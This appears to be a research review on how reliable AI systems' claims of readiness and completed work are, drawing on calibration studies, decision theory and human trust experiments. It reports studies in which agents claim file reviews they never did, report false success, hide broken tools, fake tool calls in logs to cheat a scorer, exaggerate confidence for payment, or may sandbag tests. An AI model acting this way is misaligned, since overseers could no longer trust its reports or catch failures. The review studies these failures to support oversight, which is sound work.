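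The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad solutions and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64 and Gemini's to 0.57, but neither increase was statistically significant. The bug-finding prompt is therefore a promising way to make estimates less overconfident, but it is unclear whether it also improves how they rank solutions.

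### Reports of finished work

Coding agents usually end with a summary of what they did, and seldom with a percentage. Readers take the summary as a record of events, so it can be more plainly false than a forecast. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents had done the work they reported. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, with tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened.

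In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and their combined share ranged from 59% to 96% across models. The table shows how six of the models reported their incomplete reviews.

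| Model | Runs with a file unread | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |

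The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed full coverage falsely, but it often failed to mention that its review was incomplete, so a reader who checked only for false statements would have found few problems in its reports. Claude Opus 5 always said whether its review was complete, and its statement was false more often than not. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, and the false claims did not come mainly from agents that had missed only one or two files.

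The researchers had planted defects in the files to test whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but readers of their reports would have known that some files still needed checking.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subordinate agents or forbade it. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

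The 67.9% comes from large, nested collections, which the researchers chose partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it is not an estimate for everyday work. They relied on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the wording of the reports, but software counted the opened files directly.

AI systems also make inaccurate claims about their work in ordinary use, though at a lower rate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that software developers had agreed to share. They checked the reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The share of individual claims that were wrong is lower, because many reports contained several claims. The rate also mostly reflects one company's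 models, since Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses whose model was recorded.

Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Smaller numbers involved a wrong count or test result, an unsupported explanation, or credit for work done on something else. Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged the requested changes and passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". The developer found out because the original request still showed a conflict. Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though half of the cases took less than six minutes.

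Counts based on user complaints miss failures that nobody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. This is a share of objections, so it does not show how often agents' reports are inaccurate. Objections became rarer over time, but the share about inaccurate reports grew. Unnoticed failures may also be among the worst. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, including agents misrepresenting their actions, and the users thought the most severe kinds were also the hardest to notice.

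An agent can report its test results truthfully and still mislead people if the tests cover too little. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written description, with two sample cases to practise on. These cases covered only a small part of what the customer had requested. When the builders' work scored 90 or more out of 100 on the practice cases, it averaged 9.9 on six cases the builders had not seen. Wang and colleagues also found builders claiming to have completed work, contrary to their own records.

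### Claims about tools and physical tasks

Some false reports concern the agent's own tools. Smyth and colleagues describe experiments by Guo and colleagues in which tools were broken or files were missing, and agents hid the problem and reported success. They also cite investigations that found agents claiming to have taken actions they had not. OpenAI traced such claims in its o3 model to training that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the overclaiming in their own study but did not test it.

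AI agents can also tamper with the logs that researchers use to catch false reports. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 of the agents' logs and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96. The agents had expected a scorer to read the logs.

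*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. The models controlled robot arms in 30 tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance or inserting a graphics card into a computer. Most attempts took place in simulation, and another 650 used a real robot. An attempt ended only when the model declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of time or turns, even if the robot had already reached the goal. A separate program judged the outcome from the physical record without telling the model, so the researchers could compare every declaration with what had happened.

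Both agents frequently declared success after failures they could have observed. Checking each movement did not solve the problem, because a robot can carry out every action as commanded and still leave the task undone. Similarly, a robot in the rescue scenario could confirm each turn of its wheels but enter the wrong room and report the right one as searched.

RUIBench also shows how much a base rate can depend on conditions other than the model or the task. Bai and colleagues gave the same agents 13 sets of commands for moving the robot, from small fixed steps to whole operations such as picking up an object. In simulation, changing only the command set moved Claude's success rate from 45% to 81%. An agent's success rate with one set of commands would therefore be a poor basis for judging a claim the agent makes when using another.

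### Claims that are too modest

AI systems also understate their fitness, but less often than they overstate it. Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself a 17% chance of success three quarters of the way through Kaddour and colleagues' tasks but solved 27% of them. Across all their models and methods, 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%, while 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher.

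Tang and colleagues describe agents that declined to take a screenshot of a web page although they had a tool for it. Other refusals are unrelated to ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused three of Smyth and colleagues' five reviews because of security safeguards. Researchers also worry that a model might deliberately underperform when tested, in which case a poor result would understate its fitness.

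Some of the imbalance comes from what researchers have measured. Smyth and colleagues set out to measure overclaiming and had no category for an agent that did more than it reported. But the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected could err in either direction, and they were still strongly skewed towards overconfidence.

### Training models on their own results

If experience within a conversation does little to correct a model's forecasts, training on recorded outcomes might do more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024, in three text-based simulations that include household chores and online shopping. At every step the model chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, the model was rewarded according to how well each stated confidence matched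 the outcome.

For each statement, the reward is one minus its Brier score:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the true chance of success is 30%. A model that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 90% earns 0.43. No other statement earns more on average than the true chance, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

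Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in a text adventure and from 0.46 to 0.85 in online shopping. Part of this improvement may be trivial. A formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, which was higher than the trained model in two of the three simulations. But training also added information beyond the length of the attempt. After Hathidara controlled for steps and output length, the trained model's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

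He also trained the model while it acted in the household simulation. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. On the first few steps alone, discrimination improved by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward version. A control version that rewarded the model only for stating its confidence in the right format improved by 0.02, which could have been chance.

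From its first step, the trained model could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. A robot that could identify buildings too hard for it would help the rescue operator decide whether to send it in. To decide when to take over, she would also need it to detect when a particular crossing was going wrong.

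These are small models in simple simulations, and Hathidara trained the model separately for each simulation, so the results do not show that better self-prediction carries over to unfamiliar work. Fixing one kind of false report also may not remove others. OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but 94% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests were misleading. Without versions of the same models that had no such training, it is impossible to tell whether the training lowered the rate.

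## How much a claim should move the decision

When a system reports that it is ready, the operator has to judge how likely it is to succeed, given that report, and whether that is likely enough to rely on it. Probability theory offers standard methods for both judgments, and physicians use them to interpret a test result and decide whether to treat a patient.

Suppose two imaginary systems, System A and System B (unrelated to Robots A and B in the earlier table), each complete 60% of the jobs an operator might give them. A system counts as fit for a job if it would complete that job. Before every job, each system reports either "ready" or "not ready". Both report "ready" before 90% of the jobs they are fit for. Before jobs they are unfit for, System A reports "ready" 70% of the time and System B 20% of the time.

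### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a report is how often the system gives it when fit, divided by how often it gives it when unfit. The ratio for "ready" is 90/70, or about 1.3, for System A and 90/20, or 4.5, for System B. A report with a ratio of 1 carries no information about fitness, because the system gives it equally often whether or not it is fit.

The operator multiplies the ratio by the odds of success. A base rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If System A reports "ready", the odds become 1.5 × 90/70, or about 1.93, which is a probability of 1.93/2.93, or 66%. If System B reports "ready", the odds become 6.75 and the probability is 87%. System A's claim should raise her estimate by only six points.

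*Likelihood ratios*, an article on medical tests, points out that the ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. But the chance of success after a system says "ready" does. If System B moved to harder work and completed only 30% of its jobs, its "ready" would mean a 66% chance of success, the same as System A's on the easier work.

System A's reports have an AUROC of 0.60 and System B's have 0.85. Most of the coding agents' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment scored between 0.5 and 0.65, much closer to System A's.

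### The threshold for relying

Let p be the chance of success, G the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure, both compared with the operator doing the job by hand. On average, relying on the system gains pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 9, the threshold is 90%, so the operator should rely on the system only when its chance of success is higher. A "ready" report from either system leaves the chance of success below the threshold. System B succeeds on 87% of the jobs for which it reports "ready". In 1,000 jobs, it would report "ready" 620 times and fail on 80 of them, so relying on it each time would gain 540 and lose 720.

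Pauker and Kassirer developed an equivalent formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the formula in *The threshold model revisited* and point out that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's own values. An operator who minds losing a robot twice as much as the figure of 9 implies should use 18, which raises her threshold to about 95%.

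### Adding a trial

Suppose the operator can also run a short trial, which a fit system passes 95% of the time and an unfit one 20% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and she multiplies the odds by it as she did for the claim. The table shows the results for 1,000 jobs. The last column is the total gain or loss if she relies on the system whenever she has the evidence in the first column.

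| Evidence | Fit | Unfit | Chance of success | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% | −3,000 |
| "Ready" from System A | 540 | 280 | 66% | −1,980 |
| "Ready" from System B | 540 | 80 | 87% | −180 |
| Trial passed, no claim | 570 | 80 | 88% | −150 |
| "Ready" from System A, trial passed | 513 | 56 | 90% | +9 |
| "Ready" from System B, trial passed | 513 | 16 | 97% | +369 |

System A's claim and trial together bring the chance to 90.2%, just above the threshold. The seemingly small difference between 90% and 97% matters because System A leaves the operator barely better off than if she did every job by hand.

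A trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends Pauker and Kassirer's earlier model to cases where a test is available, and derives the lower and upper probabilities between which the test is worth running. In the example, these limits would be about 65.5% and 99.3% if the trial were free. Below the lower limit, the chance of success would stay under 90% even after a pass, and above the upper limit, it would stay over 90% even after a fail. System A's "ready" gives a 65.9% chance of success, which is just high enough to justify a free trial. If each trial cost more than about a hundredth of the gain from a successful job, the costs would exceed System A's total gain of 9. For System B, a trial could cost more than half the gain from a successful job and still be worthwhile.

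These figures can also be used to judge the operator. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the best choice that information allows. By this standard, an operator who relies on System B after it passes a trial has done nothing wrong in the 16 cases where it fails.

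Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss. People may rely on the system too often or too rarely, or they may rely on it the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. The ideal operator would use System B for 529 of the 1,000 jobs, and it would fail on 16 of them. If another operator used it for 529 jobs chosen at random, it would fail on about 212. Telling the second operator to trust the system less would not fix that, because she needs to pay attention to which jobs the evidence supports using it for.

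### When the claim and the trial share errors

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the claim and the trial err independently. Among unfit systems, those that report "ready" must be no more likely to pass the trial than those that report "not ready", and the same must hold among fit systems. The assumption fails if the claim and the trial depend on the same faulty information. For example, a robot whose map omits a hole may report "ready" and then pass a simulated trial that uses the same map.

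In the worst case, the system reports "ready" before all 80 of the unfit jobs on which it passes the trial. The chance of success after a "ready" and a pass is then 513 out of 593, or 86.5%, for either system, and the operator should do the job by hand. System A has almost no margin, because it breaks even at 57 unfit jobs with both a "ready" and a pass, and 56 are expected even if the report and the trial are independent. For System B, independence implies only 16, so it can tolerate a good deal of overlap.

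Asking the same system again is an extreme case. If the operator treated every answer from System A as new evidence, eight reports of "ready" would appear to raise the chance of success to 92%. But if the system always gives the same answer about the same job, the chance is still 66%. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) gives the same warning about repeating a medical test under the same conditions, and recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test.

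Asking other AI systems may add less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

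### Claims that cost nothing

The likelihood ratio of a system's report can also change if someone gains when people believe it. Suppose a developer earns a fee whenever an operator uses System B and loses nothing when it fails. Displaying "ready" costs the developer nothing, so it could make more money by having the system display it before every job. The report would then appear whether or not the system was fit, so its likelihood ratio would fall from 4.5 to 1. An operator who understood this would go back to the base rate of 60%.

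Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender who knows more than the receiver, and whose interests differ from the receiver's, will reveal only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. Wolitzky (2024) uses a simple version to show why in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course.

Suppose a system's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The operator wants to estimate it accurately, but the developer does best when her estimate is 10 points too high. She could not trust exact figures, because the developer would have a system with a 50% chance report 60%. But she could believe a system that reported only "low" for anything below 30% and "high" for anything above, and she would then estimate 15% after "low" and 65% after "high". If the true chance is exactly 30%, the developer wants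 her to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates. Below 30% the developer does better with "low", and above it with "high", so the reports are honest but vague. If the developer wanted her estimate to be at least 25 points too high, even these two reports would stop being credible. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, such as "use the system", no information gets through.

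In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems that earn a fee whenever a user delegates a task to them. They point out that nobody has to design such an incentive, since training on human approval can also lead to deceptive behaviour. In their two-round model, honest reporting cannot last, because a user who believed every report was honest would put any failure down to bad luck, and the system could then exaggerate without penalty.

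The researchers then gave a language model, gpt-oss-120b, the system's role. For each task, they told it that its chance of success was either 85% or 15%, that it was paid only if the user delegated, and that its report did not have to be true. It reported 85% for 98% of the tasks where that was true and for 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Because the model was told its true chances, poor self-knowledge cannot explain the exaggeration. But the prompt invited strategic behaviour, so the result shows how a model can respond to this incentive, not how often models exaggerate in ordinary use.

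The incentive also made the model's reports less useful on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time inside it. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the exaggerated reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of the benefit of delegating to an honest system. A user who knew exactly how the system exaggerated would recover less than a third of that loss. The rest can't be recovered because no correction can separate tasks that get the same report, as with Robot A in the earlier table.

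Language models sometimes reveal what they know even when their interests differ from the user's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Without further guidance, the models reported the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who had learned the pattern could subtract the bias and recover the truth. But being vague would not have helped the models against such a receiver, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do when vagueness would help them.

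### What gives a claim weight

The operator can estimate the likelihood ratio from past reports and outcomes, but the estimate is very uncertain when the record is short. If System B had been unfit for ten past jobs and had reported "ready" before two of them, its observed rate of false "ready" reports would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 56%. At that rate, the chance of success after a "ready" report would fall from 87% to 71%.

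A track record can also discourage exaggeration if a failure would lose the system future work. In Arghal and colleagues' model, this effect weakens as the user's trust grows. Once a strategic system's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, the system exaggerates on every hard task, however much it values future work.

Penalizing false claims works more directly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, the deduction is 9 points, which matches the stakes in the worked example. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and notes that the incentive does not ensure that a model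 knows its own chance of being right.

Telling a model about the penalty for an error may have little effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point. A model that often abstains may therefore be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the penalty for an error. Moon also cites a case study in which four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

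A system's claim to be ready is also informative only if the system sometimes reports that it is unfit. In Arghal and colleagues' model, when all strategic systems claim high confidence, a system that reports low confidence is identified as honest and gets work in the next round. But a system that declined jobs at random would provide no information, so the operator needs to know that the system admits unfitness for the jobs it would have failed.

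### When the system reports that it is not fit

The same calculation works for "not ready". System A reports "not ready" before 10% of the jobs it is fit for and 30% of those it is unfit for, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the chance of success falls from 60% to 33%. For System B, the figures are 10% and 80%, the ratio is 1/8, and the chance falls to 16%. System A's "not ready" is much stronger evidence than its "ready", because a system that usually overclaims seldom reports that it is unfit.

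At the original stakes, the operator would do the job by hand after "not ready" from either system, just as she would with no report. But if the robot is cheap and steering it by hand would take hours while survivors wait, a success might gain 3 and a failure lose 1, which makes the threshold 25%. She should then send System A even after "not ready", but not System B.

In 1,000 jobs, System A would report "not ready" 180 times. Standing down each time would avoid 120 failures, saving 120, but lose 60 successes worth 180. System B would report "not ready" 380 times, and standing down each time would save 320 but lose the same 180 in successes. If nobody could do the job by hand, each missed success would be a greater loss, and the threshold would be lower still.

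A passed trial can also justify using a system that reported itself unfit. If System B reports "not ready" and then passes the trial, its chance of success rises from 16% to 47%, provided that errors in the report and the trial are independent. That is high enough to send the robot when the threshold is 25%, but far too low when it is 90%.

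## How people read a machine's stated confidence

The operator in the worked examples knew how often each system reported "ready" when it was unfit. People seldom have such a record for a new machine, and they tend to interpret its confidence much as they would a person's. In most experiments on this, a person or an AI system offers an answer as advice, with some degree of confidence, and a participant decides whether to use it. A claim of fitness before a job is harder to judge because there is no answer to inspect yet, so people may depend on the stated confidence even more.

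### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists first studied this with human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence affected how much they thought an adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone used the term *confidence heuristic* for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

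Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is often sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the two often go together when advisers express the confidence they feel, although the link can be weak. Someone who knows nothing else about two colleagues will probably do better by following the more confident one. This works less well with a coding agent whose stated confidence barely differs between its good and bad solutions.

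Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurts a witness's credibility more when the witness was sure of it. In the first of their two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. Students found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one until the transcript revealed a mistake about when a thief had left a room. After that, they found the unsure witness more credible.

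In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They believed the confident witness at first, but found the unsure one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it apparently changed how participants interpreted the confident witness's certainty about everything else.

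MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy only until they get evidence about how well the two match. The ability to use that evidence may develop with age. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

Sah and colleagues tested when evidence of an adviser's accuracy removes the advantage of confidence. They asked 184 people to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of winning $100. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. For the first five photographs, the adviser named a ten-pound range with either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and was either right every time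 or wrong every time. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave the confident, inaccurate ones low credibility ratings.

In a second study, Sah and colleagues withheld information about advisers' accuracy or charged participants for it. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Confidence therefore loses its advantage when people can see advisers' errors at little or no cost. Participants were also less interested in buying performance data about more confident advisers.

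Some people are warier of high confidence even when they have no track record to judge by. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert if their confidence varied, and they could gain credibility by being less confident on average while varying their confidence more. Robot C in the earlier table, whose confidence varied widely, might therefore seem more expert to such people than Robot B.

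### Wording and length

Experiments with AI systems often fail to separate whether people notice the stated confidence, whether they follow it, and whether they can tell when it is wrong. A person may notice a hedge and ignore it, or follow a percentage that is far too high.

A chatbot often gives only an answer and an explanation, so users have to infer its confidence from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these inferences with the probabilities that language models assigned internally to their answers. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the internal probabilities. The questions were multiple-choice academic questions or trivia.

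The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the three models answered 55%, 50% and 63% of them correctly. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did. The explanations conveyed the models' uncertainty poorly, so participants had little chance of noticing it.

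In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence at three different lengths, and 179 people read them. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was worded more confidently. Longer explanations also made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Using these responses, Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

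Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
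| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I would answer it's" about two thirds of the time even though it states no level of confidence, so leaving out a hedge may come across as fairly confident. "Most likely" allows for error, yet people relied on it as often as on "I am sure". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that.

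It may also matter whose uncertainty the phrase describes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The impersonal version may sound like a general disclaimer rather than a comment on the particular answer. The first-person version also sounds more human, which can itself affect trust.

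Hedging can also do harm, because people may reject answers that are right. If only 4% of people use an answer that follows "I'm not sure", nearly all the correct hedged answers go unused. Whether people are better off overall depends on how often hedged answers are wrong and on what people do instead of using them. If a system hedges every answer, its hedges don't help people decide which answers to use.

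### Following the stated confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI system's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. The 126 participants tried to identify cities from photographs, with three choices for each. They answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

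| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point change in the AI's stated confidence moved adoption of its advice by 13 to 17 points, although the advice was equally accurate. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right ones when it was underconfident. Each error roughly halved the benefit these participants got from having the AI.

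Accurate confidence can help people choose which advice to follow. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 participants judge from basic personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 of these judgments for a possible bonus. The AI was right on 32 of them. There were five groups of roughly 50 people:

| Help from the AI | Average score |
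|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, and the fact that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestion with confidence for each case | 82.5% |
| Suggestion with the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Knowing the overall accuracy added little because, like Robot A's constant 70%, it was the same for every case.

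The last group of participants saw the closest thing in these experiments to a machine's account of its own fitness. Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict the AI's mistakes and used it to sort the people the AI judged into groups. For each case, the display showed the AI's accuracy on similar people, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy. This was meant to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but participants did no better with it than with ordinary confidence figures. The second model predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, so it provided limited information.

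Behzad and colleagues suggest that describing an AI's strengths and weaknesses helped people match their trust to it slightly better than showing its confidence alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who saw the description did not agree more strongly that the AI knew its limitations.

People seem to react much less to hedging in everyday use than in experiments that vary only the opening phrase. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 user replies to chatbots from public or donated conversations. A language model sorted the replies by whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer, checked it by asking for support or confirmation, or disputed it. When an answer contained uncertain wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 4% higher, after controlling for topic,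 answer length and chatbot model.

Refusals were much more strongly associated with checking and disputing. The ratio of checking to accepting was 83% higher after an answer that included a refusal, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was 109% higher. People seeking information were especially likely to dispute a refusal. A chatbot's claim that it cannot or should not do something may therefore meet more resistance than its admission that it is unsure, perhaps because a refusal leaves the user without what they asked for.

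These are associations, and models may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. Biswas and Lin would also count a reply as accepted if the user read a hedge, looked up the answer elsewhere and carried on. The effect may also be small because people stop noticing hedges when most answers contain them. Uncertain wording appeared in 62% of the responses from Grok, one of the chatbots in the collection.

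### Recognising misplaced confidence

Most participants in the city experiment who had an overconfident or underconfident AI thought its confidence was about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. However, Li and colleagues did not show participants which answers were correct, so participants could compare the AI's percentages only with their own knowledge of the cities.

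In the income experiment, using the AI's stated confidence both helped and harmed people's decisions. Four of the AI's eight wrong suggestions came with a low confidence figure and four with a misleadingly high one. People who saw the figures were less likely to follow the wrong suggestions with low figures, and more likely to follow the wrong ones with high figures, than people who saw only suggestions. The description of strengths and weaknesses had the same two effects. Participants used the figures but could not tell which ones to ignore, even though they learned the right answer after every decision.

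Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme mismatch in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its accuracy on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

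The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on a set of puzzles where its stated confidence was high whenever it was right and low whenever it was wrong. On a second set, where this pattern was reversed, the gain was only two points. Fregosi and colleagues describe this as the effect of calibration, but it's also an extreme test of discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 1 on the first set and 0 on the second. Real systems usually fall between these extremes, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to them. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which participants saw in a fixed order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

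Over the session, the high and low confidence labels were accurate eight times and misleading seven times. Someone who ignored them would have done almost as well, but participants kept responding to them.

The misleading labels did more damage by making people reject right answers than by making them accept wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues looked at participants who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, and scored how often these participants kept their answer relative to how often they switched. A score above 1 means that keeping it was more common. The score was 0.54 when the AI's stated confidence was accurate and 6.29 when it was misleadingly low. A similar score for giving up a right answer after wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46 when the AI's confidence was misleadingly high, so participants still kept the right answer more often than they gave it up.

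On a four-point scale, participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence fitted the facts (2.21) than when it did not (2.09). Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that people intuitively detected the mismatch, but the gap is small and could be due to differences between the puzzles. The confidence label had a much larger effect, with advice scoring 2.48 when confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low.

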